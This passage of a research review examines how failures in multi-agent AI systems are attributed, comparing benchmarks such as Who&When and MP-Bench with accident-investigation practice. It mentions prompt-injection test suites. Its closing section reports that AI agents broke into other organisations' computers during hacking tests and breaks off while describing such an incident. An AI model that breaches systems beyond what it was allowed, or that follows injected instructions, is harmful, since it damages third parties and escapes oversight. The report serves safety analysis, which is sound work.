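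| Cognitive errors | The checking agent tested only the format. The payment agent treated 5000 as dollars. | Outputs and reasoning traces |

Sorting the causes this way draws attention back to the approval step, but it is harder to do with teams of agents. When the lookup agent returned "5000", it made a cognitive error, but the same message was a contextual factor for the payment agent, which received poor information. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge a similar overlap between system and contextual factors, and advise using whichever category suggests a repair. That works for a single investigation, but it could make counts unreliable if different investigators put the same fact in different categories.

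A bigger gap is that none of the three categories covers the manager. Ezell and colleagues describe an aviation scheme whose top level is organisational influences, but their system factors go no further than design and development. An investigator using their framework could report that somebody had removed the software's approval step, but would have no obvious place to record the reason, which was that customers were waiting two days for their money. Ezell and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive, and a company could add an organisational category without changing the rest.

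### Comparing many incidents

Investigating one loss cannot show whether other companies are having the same trouble. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compiled 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 2026. Every record must have a source and a word-for-word quotation supporting it. The other fields cover:

- the type of system, what it could do, and how far it acted without human approval
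- what set the event off, and whether the agent acted, was the target, or produced something that a person acted on
- the consequences, and whether anyone suffered real harm
- any safeguards, whether something bypassed them, and what the company did afterwards

If the source does not establish one of these facts, the record must mark that fact as missing. The registry also separates real harm from demonstrations of what could go wrong. EchoLeak counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

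Comparing the records revealed a gap in how developers test agents. In 92 of the records, something went wrong without an attacker, and 87 of those events caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues compared these with InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 security tests that all involve an attacker's instruction hidden in a tool's response. A team of agents could pass every test and still make harmful mistakes when there is no attacker, such as sending a customer $5,000 instead of 5,000 yen.

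The registry is much less informative about remedies. It cannot supply failure rates, because it does not count the agents that ran without incident. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not describe how the safeguards performed, so the data cannot show which safeguards work. Kumar and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. The registry also depends on what companies make public. A record of the refund loss might show that nobody approved the payment, but it would mention the dropped rule only if someone had disclosed it.

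### Deciding what to repair first

Most companies cannot deal with eight or nine factors at once, and the counterfactual test does not rank them. All five but-for causes of the refund loss pass the test equally, so ranking them requires another principle.

The ATSB ranks what it calls safety issues, which are problems in an organisation or system that could affect later operations, by future risk. Investigators consider the worst realistic outcome of each issue, judge how severe and how likely it is, and class the issue as critical, significant or minor. An issue can rank highly even if it had nothing to do with the accident that brought it to light. The ATSB declines to rank factors by how much they contributed to an accident, partly because the parties involved tend to favour whichever factor suits them, and partly because readers would take the top one as the culprit.

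A dispute over a Boeing 747 that overran a runway at Bangkok in 1999 shows what listing several causes can achieve. The captain had cancelled a go-around, an order to abandon the landing and try again. Four critics argued that this was the most critical event and that the Bureau's report had given it too little weight. The Bureau replied that it was one of five actions by the crew that had contributed. Investigators could not establish what had led to the captain's decision, but they traced the other four actions to conditions that could produce another accident, including weaknesses in the airline's training and procedures for wet runways. The Bureau was defending its own work, but its reply is persuasive because the captain's decision, though the most conspicuous mistake, gave investigators the least to fix.

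Ranking by future risk would also change the order of repairs in the refund case. A developer who followed the decisive-error rule would start with the planning agent's instructions, while one who considered future risk would probably start by making the payment software reject any amount that does not match the order. That check would prevent many kinds of error with little delay. Restoring human approval would guard against mistakes nobody has thought of, but would make customers wait.

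This kind of assessment takes too much judgement and time to repeat for every failed run. Attribution tools could make it easier by returning every step whose correction would have made the run succeed, not only the earliest. That would have given the refund company four places to intervene instead of one. The list would still omit the approval rule, but it would include the payment agent's step, where the company could add the check against the order.

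## Is there a single cause to find?

A tool that listed every step whose correction would have saved the run would need a precise test for including a step. The usual test is whether the run would have succeeded if one action had been corrected. The result depends on what later agents do after the correction, which the 2025 definition of a decisive error leaves unclear.

### What happens after the corrected step

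In the study that introduced Who&When, Zhang and colleagues write that the actions after the corrected step are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that every later action is also correct. Correcting the first mistake in a run would then always produce success if the task was possible, because no mistake comes before it and the adjustment removes every mistake after it. The rule picks the earliest step whose correction produces success, so it would return the first mistake in the log.

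That mistake could be harmless. Suppose the planning agent in the refund case asks for both the amount and the currency but misspells the customer's name. The lookup agent finds the right order by its number, so the misspelling has no effect. The lookup agent then returns "5000" without specifying yen, and the company sends $5,000 as before. If someone corrects the spelling and every later action, the customer receives 5,000 yen. The misspelling therefore passes the test, and because it came first, it counts as the decisive error under the rule.

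Zhang and colleagues almost certainly did not intend this, since they say in the same passage that not every mistake makes a run fail. They more likely meant that the later agents would run again and respond to the corrected message. Jin and colleagues define the test this way, and *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that replaces one step and reruns the steps after it. On a rerun, correcting the spelling changes nothing, and the rule points to the lookup agent.

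Rerunning creates a different problem. Suppose the planning agent copies another customer's account number and the lookup agent leaves out the currency. Nothing later in the run checks the account, and the refund succeeds only if the right person receives the right amount. Correcting the account number sends $5,000 to the right customer, while correcting the currency sends 5,000 yen to the wrong one:

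failure = wrong account or wrong amount

Each mistake is enough to make the run fail, so correcting only one does not save it. The set of decisive errors is therefore empty, even though both mistakes are visible in the log. The but-for test likewise finds no cause when each of two commands would have ruined a batch of goods on its own. Correcting both steps would save the refund, but a tool that must return one step cannot return both.

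| Version of the refund case | If every later action becomes correct | If the later agents run again |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Planning agent's vague request | Planning agent's vague request |
| Harmless misspelling, then missing currency | Planning agent's misspelling | Lookup agent's missing currency |
| Wrong account and missing currency | Planning agent's wrong account | No decisive error |

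The two interpretations give the same answer when a run contains only one mistake. The injected failures in Who&When Pro come close to this, but each has a single starting point only because somebody inserted it.

### Choosing among several decisive errors

More than one step can pass the test even on a rerun, as all four do in the original refund case. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges this possibility, and *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) attributes it to errors spreading from one step to the next. Jin and colleagues call the root cause "unique by definition", but it is unique only because the rule discards every other qualifying step. Another rule could select a different single step.

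Chen, Wang and colleagues use such a rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). For each of the 220 failed runs in their benchmark, TraceElephant, annotators looked for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent is supposed to catch it, the run is still recoverable until the later agent misses it. Chen and colleagues therefore name the agent that missed the error instead of the one that introduced it.

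In the refund case, this rule moves the blame from the start of the log to the end. The request at step 1 did not make the loss inevitable, because three agents could still have corrected it. By Chen and colleagues' formula, failure became inevitable only when the payment agent sent the money. By their example of the agent that misses an invented fact, the blame would instead fall on the checking agent, provided the company had told it to look for missing currencies.

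These differences affect how to read the scores. Jin and colleagues trained one model on labels meant to mark the earliest decisive error, then tested it on both Who&When and TraceElephant. Some of the answers marked wrong on TraceElephant may be right under the rule the model learned.

The people who labelled Who&When did not strictly apply the formula either. Under their guide, they had to choose an agent before a step. If several agents had made mistakes, they were to pick the one whose mistake was most serious, and the guide allowed for "some subjectivity". The formula instead finds the earliest qualifying step first, then takes the agent that acted there. An annotator who thought that leaving out "yen" was worse than asking a vague question would be correct, under the guide, to name the lookup agent. Seriousness also does not settle whether the later agents should run again or become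 correct, so the guide supports neither interpretation of the definition.

The models in the 2025 study had to answer other questions, which varied by prompt. With the all-at-once prompt, they had to name the agent directly responsible and the step where that agent first made a mistake. With the binary-search prompt, they had to find the "most critical mistake". With the step-by-step prompt, they had to judge whether the latest action contained an error that could hinder the task. A model that read the logs perfectly could give a different answer to each prompt, and at most one of those answers would match the label.

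### A second look at the labels

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and judged the label uncertain in 14. It found three reasons for the uncertainty, and some cases had more than one.

In nine cases, the agents made several separate attempts at the task within one run. One team searching for a web page tried scrolling to it, then tried a calendar, then made two more attempts. Each attempt could fail through its own mistake, so it makes little sense to look for a single mistake that made the whole run fail.

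In five cases, the problem arose from the interaction between two agents. During the calendar attempt, the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist. The browsing agent did not report this and clicked something unrelated instead. Ma and colleagues consider it inappropriate to blame either agent alone.

In seven cases, the reviewers could find no clear error at the labelled step. That number is worrying, but it comes from one team's review, and the team whose work they reviewed might disagree.

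The uncertainty matters for measuring models. On the 15 cases with clear labels, GPT-4o found the right step 44% of the time and GPT-5 53%. On the 14 uncertain ones, they scored 24% and 7%. GPT-5, the newer model, did better only on the clear cases, as one would expect if many of the uncertain labels were wrong or arbitrary. With so few cases, this could also be chance.

Ma and colleagues also found that several different changes could each repair the same failed run. Their method, DoVer, tests a separate repair for each attempt within a run. The finding is direct evidence against assuming that a correction would work in only one place in a failed run. It is weaker evidence about which agent was at fault, because DoVer mostly edits the coordinating agent's messages. A clearer instruction may rescue a run even if the original was good enough and another agent failed to follow it.

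### MP-Bench

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark that drops the single label. It contains 289 logs from the same kinds of systems and tasks as Who&When. Three experts with at least five years' experience in AI independently reviewed every log, spending about 346 hours in total. They marked each step as correct or incorrect, and for each incorrect step they explained the problem and said what the agent should have done.

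The experts often marked different steps. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. According to the paper, people disagree because they have different ideas of how the task should have gone. One analyst may think the agents should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was fine to start by writing code.

Instead of forcing the experts to agree, MP-Bench ranks the steps by how many of them marked each one. It then asks a model to find all the errors in a log, runs it several times, and ranks its answers by how often each step appears. A measure called nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) compares the two rankings. Each step earns a gain that depends on how many experts marked it, and the measure discounts that gain if the model ranks the step lower:

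DCG = sum of gain ÷ log₂(rank + 1)

nDCG = DCG of the model's ranking ÷ DCG of the best possible ranking

Suppose all three experts marked the lookup agent's step in the refund case, two marked the checking agent's and one marked the planning agent's. With gains of 3, 2 and 1, the best possible ranking scores 3 + 2/1.58 + 1/2, or about 4.76. A model that swapped the top two would score 2 + 3/1.58 + 1/2, or about 4.39. Its nDCG is 4.39 ÷ 4.76, or 0.92. If only the lookup agent's step had been accepted, the model's first choice would have scored zero.

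Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best single model, scored 0.44 on hand-built systems and 0.79 on program-built ones when the measure gave extra weight to steps everyone marked. Random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. The paper concludes that models can attribute failures well, and that the poor results on Who&When came from assuming a single right answer.

This is probably part of the explanation, but the experiment cannot show how much. The models were newer than GPT-4o, the main model in the 2025 study, and had an easier task because they could list every error. A fairer comparison would give one model the same logs and score its answers both ways.

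Other changes have improved the results while keeping the single label. Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on hand-built systems from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and reminding the model of the annotators' instructions. When Chen and colleagues gave a model each agent's inputs and details of the system as well as the agents' outputs, its accuracy on steps rose from 17% to 30%. They estimate that for at least 21% of the Who&When failures, nobody could reliably find the cause from the outputs alone.

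### How much disagreement is there?

The 16.2% figure understates how much the experts agreed. The MP-Bench experts had to mark every incorrect action, including each repetition of the same mistake, rather than choose a decisive error, so they could disagree about how bad an action had to be before it counted. One might mark a clumsy web search that the others let pass, even if all three thought the same later step had ruined the run. An expert could also miss something when reading a log of 33 steps, the average for the hand-built systems.

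The percentages also leave out every step that all three experts considered correct, and a step that one expert marked counts as much as a step that all three marked. About 65% of the individual marks fell on a step that at least one other expert had also marked.

Studies that asked for a single answer give a different impression.

| Study | Who judged | What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
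| In and colleagues | Three experts | Every incorrect step | All three marked 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked |
| Chen and colleagues | Three experts | The step where failure became inevitable | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three experts | The most serious mistake | Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels |
| Jin and colleagues | Three AI models | The root-cause step | The models were unanimous on 766 of 1,496 failures |

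Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement after allowing for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance would produce. A score of 0.64 means the annotators disagreed about 36% as much as they would have by chance. This is fairly good for such a difficult task, and a definite rule and complete records probably helped. But Chen and colleagues divided the runs among the annotators in the first round and do not say how many runs received more than one label, so it is unclear how much evidence supports the figure.

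In the study by Jin and colleagues, the judges were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the three agreed on another 346 failures, and people reviewed the remaining 384. The failed runs averaged about 26 steps, so the models would rarely have agreed by guessing. But they may share a bias. If all three tend to pick the step where an error becomes visible, they will agree on the wrong step.

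The final labels in these datasets show none of this. The experts who labelled Who&When and TraceElephant discussed their uncertain cases until everyone agreed, so each run ended up with one answer. The label looks the same whether the discussion corrected a misreading of the log or settled a choice between two equally good answers.

People and models therefore often agree on one step when they have to choose one, but not in a substantial minority of runs. Neither fact establishes how many causes a run had. Three people could agree on the earliest of four decisive errors, or disagree about a run that had only one.

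### Accident investigators disagree too

In *Comparing the identification of recommendations by different accident investigators*, Johnson, Oltedal and Holloway (2012) examined how individual investigators differ when they apply the same technique independently. These differences concerned them because safety recommendations depend on the causes investigators identify.

A later experiment, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), measured such differences using a March 2018 collision in Arizona, in which an automated Volvo operated by Uber killed a pedestrian. Thirty safety specialists and researchers analysed the collision with three methods, and again four weeks later. The methods were CAST, the newer AcciNet, and AcciMap, which arranges contributing factors by level, from equipment up to government, and draws the links between them.

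Agreement was only weak to moderate for all three methods, although CAST did significantly better than the others when the researchers compared one analyst with another. Participants disagreed this much even though the researchers gave them the factors (37 for AcciMap and 17 for CAST). They only had to decide where each factor belonged and, for AcciMap, how the factors were connected. People who had to find the factors themselves might have disagreed more. But the participants had one hour for each analysis and needed no previous experience of the methods, so trained investigators with more time might agree more.

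The same article describes two smaller comparisons. One used four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. The analyses using CAST had 65% of their causal factors in common, compared with 38% for those using AcciMap, and the overlap between the two methods was as low as 8%. In the other, three teams applied AcciMap in healthcare and drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links. The teams agreed more about the people and processes directly involved than about the organisation.

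This last result is a reason not to treat agreement as a measure of importance. If investigators reported only the causes that everyone found, they would tend to include the nurse's action and omit the staffing decision behind it. MP-Bench gives the highest repair priority to the steps that all the experts marked. That is sensible for a developer with limited time, but the most obvious mistakes are also the easiest to agree on.

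The choice of method also affects what investigators find. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to the Uber collision. They say three of the older methods, including fault trees, tend to look for faulty components and emphasise human error. Only AcciMap and CAST guided the analyst through every level of the system, from the vehicle and the road to government policy. An investigator could add a missing level to any of the methods, as they acknowledge, but regulation is easy to leave out if the method doesn't include it.

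They recommend AcciMap, which performed best overall in their assessment. They admit that its good result in one part of the assessment is unsurprising, because that part used principles from Jens Rasmussen, who also created AcciMap.

When analyses differ, In and colleagues advise developers to combine the answers of several models, preferably from different companies. In their tests, this raised the best scores from 0.44 to 0.50 on hand-built systems and from 0.79 to 0.82 on program-built ones. But *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that combining unreliable analyses adds false causes along with true ones. Ranking the steps reduces this danger, because a step that only one model names goes near the bottom. However, MP-Bench checks the models against human opinion, so a better score shows only that the combined list resembles the experts' combined list. To find out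 which steps mattered, somebody would have to correct them and rerun the system.

### Facts, conduct and selection

People who name different causes may be disagreeing about different things, and more evidence will help with only some of them.

Some disagreements are about what happened. The Who&When annotators sometimes had to visit a website to learn whether it lacked the information or the agent had failed to find it. In one ambiguous Who&When case, Chen and colleagues reran the system to recover the missing inputs, which largely settled where the failure began. Better records and reruns are the right remedy for these disagreements, but they do not always work. Ma and colleagues could confirm or reject only 30% to 60% of their proposed causes by rerunning the system.

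Other disagreements are about what an agent should have done. Two experts can agree on every event in a log and still disagree about whether writing code before searching the web was a mistake. Similarly, in the case of the nonexistent control, it is unclear whether the browsing agent had a duty to report an impossible instruction. A log doesn't show what an agent should have done, but a company can decide this in advance by writing down what each agent must check and when it must stop. If the refund company had told the checking agent to reject any amount without a currency, there would be little argument about whether that agent made a mistake.

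The remaining disagreements are about which cause to pick. People could agree on the facts of the refund case, including that all four agents made mistakes, and still name different mistakes as the cause. Studying the log further will not settle this, because the choice depends on the purpose of the analysis, such as finding something a particular person can control. A fixed rule makes the answers consistent, which researchers need to compare their tools, but the selected step is still not the only cause.

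Developers could measure how often a tool has to select one error from several by taking a sample of failed runs and estimating the net gain from correcting each suspicious step, as Liao and Liang did for their replacement actions. If only one correction reliably rescues a run, naming that step as the decisive error leaves out no other recorded step that could have saved it. If several do, a tool that names one is selecting among them. If none does, the developers should try correcting two or more steps together.

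## Does naming one cause change what is repaired and who is blamed?

A tool that names only one of several useful corrections may do no harm, because a developer who reads "planning agent, step 1" can still examine the rest of the system. A manager who reads a list of nine factors can also still respond by firing someone. Finding out whether the form of an explanation affects what people do with it requires experiments, and safety researchers have run a few.

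### Three reports of a dropped tool

In September 2017, two mechanics were tightening bolts high on a scaffold when one knocked a 3.8 kg tool loose. It fell 16 metres and landed about three metres from another crew, but nobody was hurt. For *Accident Report Interpretation*, Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018) gave 93 construction company staff one of three reports of this accident each, assigned at random, and asked every participant for three corrective actions.

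The first report was the real one, with the names changed. It was a linear account that focused on what the mechanics had failed to do. They had left the safety cords for their tools in a bag, had not laid mats to catch falling objects, and had not warned the crew below. The second took a systems approach and covered the strengths and weaknesses of five parts of the job, such as the morning briefing and the equipment. The third presented the accounts of the people involved, even where these conflicted, and its list of contributing factors consisted of the difficulties they described.

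| Report | Actions aimed at people | Actions that were punishments |
|---|---|---|
| Linear story | 27 (27.55%) | 4 |
| Systems approach | 8 (8%) | 0 |
| Multiple accounts | 5 (5.15%) | 0 |

One reader of the linear story recommended "immediate dismissal of mechanical crew". Most of the other actions aimed at people were milder, such as retraining.

This large difference fits the argument that a narrow explanation produces scapegoats. But most actions proposed in every group were aimed at the system, including 72% of those from readers of the linear story. The four punishments may have come from as few as two people. The statistical test also treated each action as independent, although each reader proposed about three, so the result is less certain than it appears.

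A bigger problem is that the second and third reports contained facts missing from the first. In the third, for example, the mechanics said that their risk assessment form would be used against them if something went wrong. Heraghty and colleagues accept that readers of the linear story might have proposed fewer actions against the workers if they had known these facts. They reply that the style of a report determines which facts its author includes. That is often true, but it means the experiment can't separate the effect of the style from the effect of the facts. Heraghty also wrote the second and third reports for the experiment, while the first was a company's routine paperwork.

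No one in the experiment read a report that named a single cause. The linear report listed six essential or contributing factors, one being that the most suitable wrench was unavailable. The experiment is therefore evidence about the effect of focusing on workers' omissions, which an investigator can do however many causes the report names.

### Context can also increase blame

A later experiment on news stories better separated the effect of wording from the effect of facts. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025), in *Language Matters*, showed 1,537 people in Germany one of three versions of an invented story about a driver who killed a pedestrian. The first used common newspaper phrasing, such as "pedestrian hit by car". The second gave the same facts but made the driver the subject of the sentences. The third added that the street had no crossing, that drivers there often broke the speed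 limit, and that five pedestrians had died in the city that year.

| | Usual wording | Driver as subject | Driver as subject, plus context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility given to the driver | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Responsibility given to the pedestrian | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Responsibility given to anything else | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Readers who approved of jail | 13.1% | 14.4% | 21.4% |
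| Readers who approved of taking away the driver's licence | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| Readers who supported redesigning the street | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |

Changing only the wording shifted some of the blame, and adding context shifted more. With context, readers put some of that blame on the road but more on the driver, and approval of jail rose by half. Support for redesigning the street rose too little to be statistically significant. One likely reason is that the added facts included speeding, which gave readers grounds to suspect this driver. The third version, which added the context, also left out a statement that the driver had overlooked the pedestrian, so the experiment did not completely isolate the effect of context.

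The German study was modelled on an American one with a more encouraging result. According to *Research* (Hannigan, 2021), a Rutgers University news item, American readers who saw crash statistics and a description of the road shifted blame from the pedestrian to the road and were more likely to support lower speeds and safer streets.

A longer list of causes could therefore lead to either repair or punishment after an agent failure. If a report on the refund loss mentioned the dropped approval rule, the company might decide to restore the rule. It might also decide to punish the manager who dropped it, especially if the report left out that customers had been waiting two days for their money.

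### Whom official reports name

People were the only reported cause in 81% of the American aviation accidents in the source that Dekker and colleagues cite, which suggests that investigators usually look no further than front-line workers. Holloway and Johnson reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*. They independently classified the causes in 114 major reports that the National Transportation Safety Board adopted between 1996 and 2004, on accidents in aviation, shipping, rail, road transport, pipelines and hazardous materials.

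By Holloway and Johnson's counts, 77% to 83% of the reports cited an organisation and 59% to 67% cited an individual, such as a pilot or a maintenance worker. Only 15 or 16 of the 114 reports cited an individual but no organisation. Even in aviation, only nine of 30 reports did. Holloway and Johnson read full reports and excluded the Board's shorter accident briefs, which may partly explain why the two sets of figures differ. Their study is strong evidence that thorough investigations don't usually attribute accidents to the operator alone.

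It also contains evidence that selecting a main cause can change the account of an accident. The Board separates the "probable cause" of an accident from contributing factors. In the 21 highway reports, human error made up about 44% of the probable causes but only about 20% of the contributing factors. Companies and regulators together made up about 37% of the probable causes and about 49% of the contributing factors. Someone who read only the probable causes would therefore get an account more focused on drivers than the Board's full reports.

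In *‘Systemic Failures’ and ‘Human Error’ in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports*, Johnson and Holloway found a sharper contrast in 27 reports. Company management accounted for about 1% of the primary causes and 27% of the contributing factors. But the reports do not distinguish the two, so Johnson and Holloway, both safety specialists, had to decide which causes were primary. The contrast may reflect how they rank causes as much as it reflects the accidents.

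The main cause need not be a person at the front line. Johnson and Holloway examined 22 American shipping reports in another study, *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents*. Companies and regulators made up about half of the probable causes, and human error about a quarter. The Board's investigators could name a company because their method allowed it, whereas most attribution tools must name an agent.

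The log can add to the bias. *Unreliable numbers* (2015), a paper on the design of number-entry devices, points out that when a device mishandles a user's correction, its log may record the result as what the user asked for. Similarly, if the lookup agent in the refund system had written "5000 yen" and the message software had deleted "yen" before saving the message, an investigator reading the log would blame the lookup agent.

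### Hospitals and the same mistake twice

Hospitals have long used root cause analysis, and the same error can recur after an investigation. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where a surgical team implanted the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a new protocol stressing the surgeon's personal responsibility for choosing the lens, and introduced training, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose the wrong lens for a different patient.

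None of these measures would have kept the second lens out of the room. They amounted to asking people to be more careful, which is roughly what a developer does with an agent by adding "always check the currency" to its prompt. But the hospital had identified two causes, including one in the conditions of the work, and still chose remedies that depended mostly on people's attention.

Peerally and colleagues say this tendency is widespread. Investigators often settle for reminders and other administrative measures when the problem is badly designed equipment or a faulty system. Peerally and colleagues partly blame the term "root cause", because it encourages a simple story with one cause or very few. Their other explanations would apply however many causes a report listed. Local staff without specialist training usually investigate, with a deadline of 45 days in the United States or 60 in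 the United Kingdom. These staff may stop at a cause that suits everyone and leave out problems that the hospital feels unable to fix. Estimates of the share of recommended actions that hospitals carry out range from 45% to 70%.

Later publications describe the remedies similarly. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (2022) cites a study by Kellogg and colleagues, which found that root cause analyses most often led to training and reinforcing existing policy. *Hospital managers’ experiences of conducting a root cause analysis* (2025) reports that the same study judged most of the proposed solutions weak and unlikely to prevent future mistakes. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, graded recommendations from 43 public hospitals and institutes in Hong Kong as strong, medium or weak.

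These grades are a substitute for measuring what matters most to patients, whether fewer of them are harmed. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* says that researchers have not rigorously studied whether root cause analysis works. This is hard to study because serious errors are rare in any one hospital. A second wrong lens within a year shows that the remedies failed once, but not whether the error became less frequent. A hospital that encourages reporting may also appear to get worse. A convincing study would compare similar hospitals using different methods and count injuries that are hard to overlook.

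Peerally and colleagues still consider the method promising. They want hospitals to employ trained investigators, check whether remedies work, and analyse many incidents together. A pattern of wrong lenses across many hospitals might lead a manufacturer to redesign the product, which no single hospital could do. The recommendation to analyse incidents together partly supports the builders of attribution tools, because a company can sort thousands of agent failures far more easily than a health service can sort thousands of injuries.

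### Twenty-two postmortems from one agent system

The closest evidence on AI agents comes from *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026). Wu runs a personal assistant that carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results through messaging apps. Over eight weeks, its automated checks initially missed 22 failures. Wu worked with Anthropic's model Claude to write a postmortem, or full causal analysis, of each one.

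In one incident, a malformed character in downloaded text cut short a request to a language model, causing an error message. A logging function sent the message through the same channel as the data, so the system stored it as research material. Another model, asked to find themes in that material, wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI platform Hugging Face, and the user received it as a routine digest.

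Wu divides the causes of such an incident into a trigger, an amplifier that spreads the error and a concealer that hides it. Here the malformed character was the trigger and the logging function was the amplifier. Cleaning up that character would have prevented this false report, but another malformed character could have started the same sequence. The most important of Wu's several repairs was a single command that kept error messages out of the data.

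Wu's account gives some support to both sides. One precise repair broke the chain, as the builders of attribution tools would hope. Wu also describes a problem that went through five attempted fixes when the right solution was to copy one file. But extra defences can also cause failures. A program that Wu added to keep the system's settings as intended led to three further incidents. A developer who responds to a long list of causes by adding a safeguard for each could make the system harder to understand without making it safer.

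The best place for a repair was often somewhere other than where the trouble started. Wu reports that every recurrence followed a fix that dealt only with the trigger. In one case, Wu corrected a missing line of code in one script, and two days later an automated tool made the same mistake in eight others. When Wu turned the lesson from a failure into an automatic check of all the code, none of those failures had recurred by the end of the study, although some of the checks were only weeks old.

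The failures that lasted longest arose between parts that each worked. A backup job failed for 60 days because the operating system did not let scheduled jobs use the external disk. The operating system also blocked the tools Wu was using to investigate, which returned empty results that looked normal. In a shorter incident, an agent saved notes under a filename that the surrounding software reserved for a control signal. The software then instructed the model to answer every message with a code, and another component removed the code before sending the reply, so the user received nothing for 13 hours.

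An attribution tool could reasonably identify the step where the agent saved its notes, since a different filename would have prevented the silence. A developer might then tell the agent to avoid that filename. Wu instead blocked agents from writing to any file with a special meaning, which also protects against the same mistake with other filenames.

Wu compared the first 15 incidents with the system's governance checks, which are automated rules about how it should be configured and behave. The checks in place beforehand would not have fully prevented any of the incidents and would have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, they missed the problem because nobody had thought to check for anything of that kind. Wu judged that the safeguards added afterwards would at least half-block the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases.

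The first figure supports the builders' critics, who expect the next accident to come from a combination nobody has considered. The second supports the builders, because it suggests that learning from particular failures is worthwhile even if it doesn't anticipate new ones. However, Wu included only failures that had already got past the automated checks, so a prevention rate near zero was almost guaranteed. The 87% is a judgement by Wu and Claude, who built the safeguards together, although they tested new safeguards by deliberately causing the problem each was meant to catch. The study also covers only one system. Every incident in it received a full analysis, so it offers no comparison with developers who were told only one cause.

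### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have randomly assigned developers single-cause or multi-cause reports of the same agent failures and compared what they did next. Researchers have mostly tested the diagnostic methods, either against expert opinion (In and colleagues) or with reruns (Ma and colleagues). Some work has involved developers, such as a 2025 paper by Epperson and colleagues cited in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026), but that paper is about interactive debugging of multi-agent systems, not how many causes a report should name.

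A good experiment would vary the number of causes separately from the amount of background information, which Heraghty and colleagues could not do. It would need four versions of each report. For the refund loss they might be:

| | Log only | Log and company records |
|---|---|---|
| One cause named | The planning agent's vague request | The same request, with the records attached |
| Several causes listed | The four agents' mistakes | The four mistakes and the dropped approval rule |

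Each developer would receive only one type of report, because reading a long list once might prompt them to look for more causes the next time. A fifth group could receive the log with no diagnosis. The diagnoses should be wrong as often as those from real tools. Even the best method covered earlier missed the labelled step in nearly half of the Who&When runs, and a wrong answer may do more damage when it is the only one given.

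The developers would then have a fixed amount of time to repair a working copy of the system, which is a better test than asking for recommendations because people can recommend things they would never do. The researchers would run each repaired system many times, alongside an unrepaired copy, on three sets of tasks. The first would repeat the original failures, the second would test the same weakness with new tasks, such as refunds in euros, and the third would use ordinary tasks to reveal any damage from the repair. To measure blame, the researchers could ask each developer to divide responsibility among the agents, the engineers, the managers and the supplier of the model, and to say whether anyone should face discipline.

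The experiment would not have to be enormous. Suppose developers' success rates on the new tasks vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula gives:

developers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 10)² ≈ 63

Both comparisons use data from all four versions, so about 126 developers, not counting the group with no diagnosis, would be enough to test the effects of the number of causes and the background information. Testing whether the effect of one depends on the other would take about four times as many.

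If developers who read one cause repaired the original failures faster and did just as well on the new tasks, the case for a single answer would be much stronger. If they did worse on the new tasks, that would be evidence for the critics' view that naming one cause leads to narrow repairs. If the company records made a large difference and the number of causes made little, the main fault of today's tools would be that they use only the log, and returning a longer list of steps would not help much.

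AI coding agents now make many repairs themselves. Researchers could test them in the same way at much lower cost, with thousands of repairs for each type of report. Wu found that Claude tended to match symptoms to plausible fixes very quickly, and Wu introduced a rule requiring a full causal diagram before any change. A trial with coding agents could show whether such a rule improves repairs, but researchers would still need people to test whom a manager would blame.

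## Where the explanation stopped in recent AI agent incidents

Since July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their agents breaking into other organisations' computers during tests. An investigator could stop at what the agent did, or go on to examine the training that made the act likely, the design of the test, the monitoring, or the decisions of the people in charge. The stopping point matters because a company is more likely to fix the problems it names in its own account.

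### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone.

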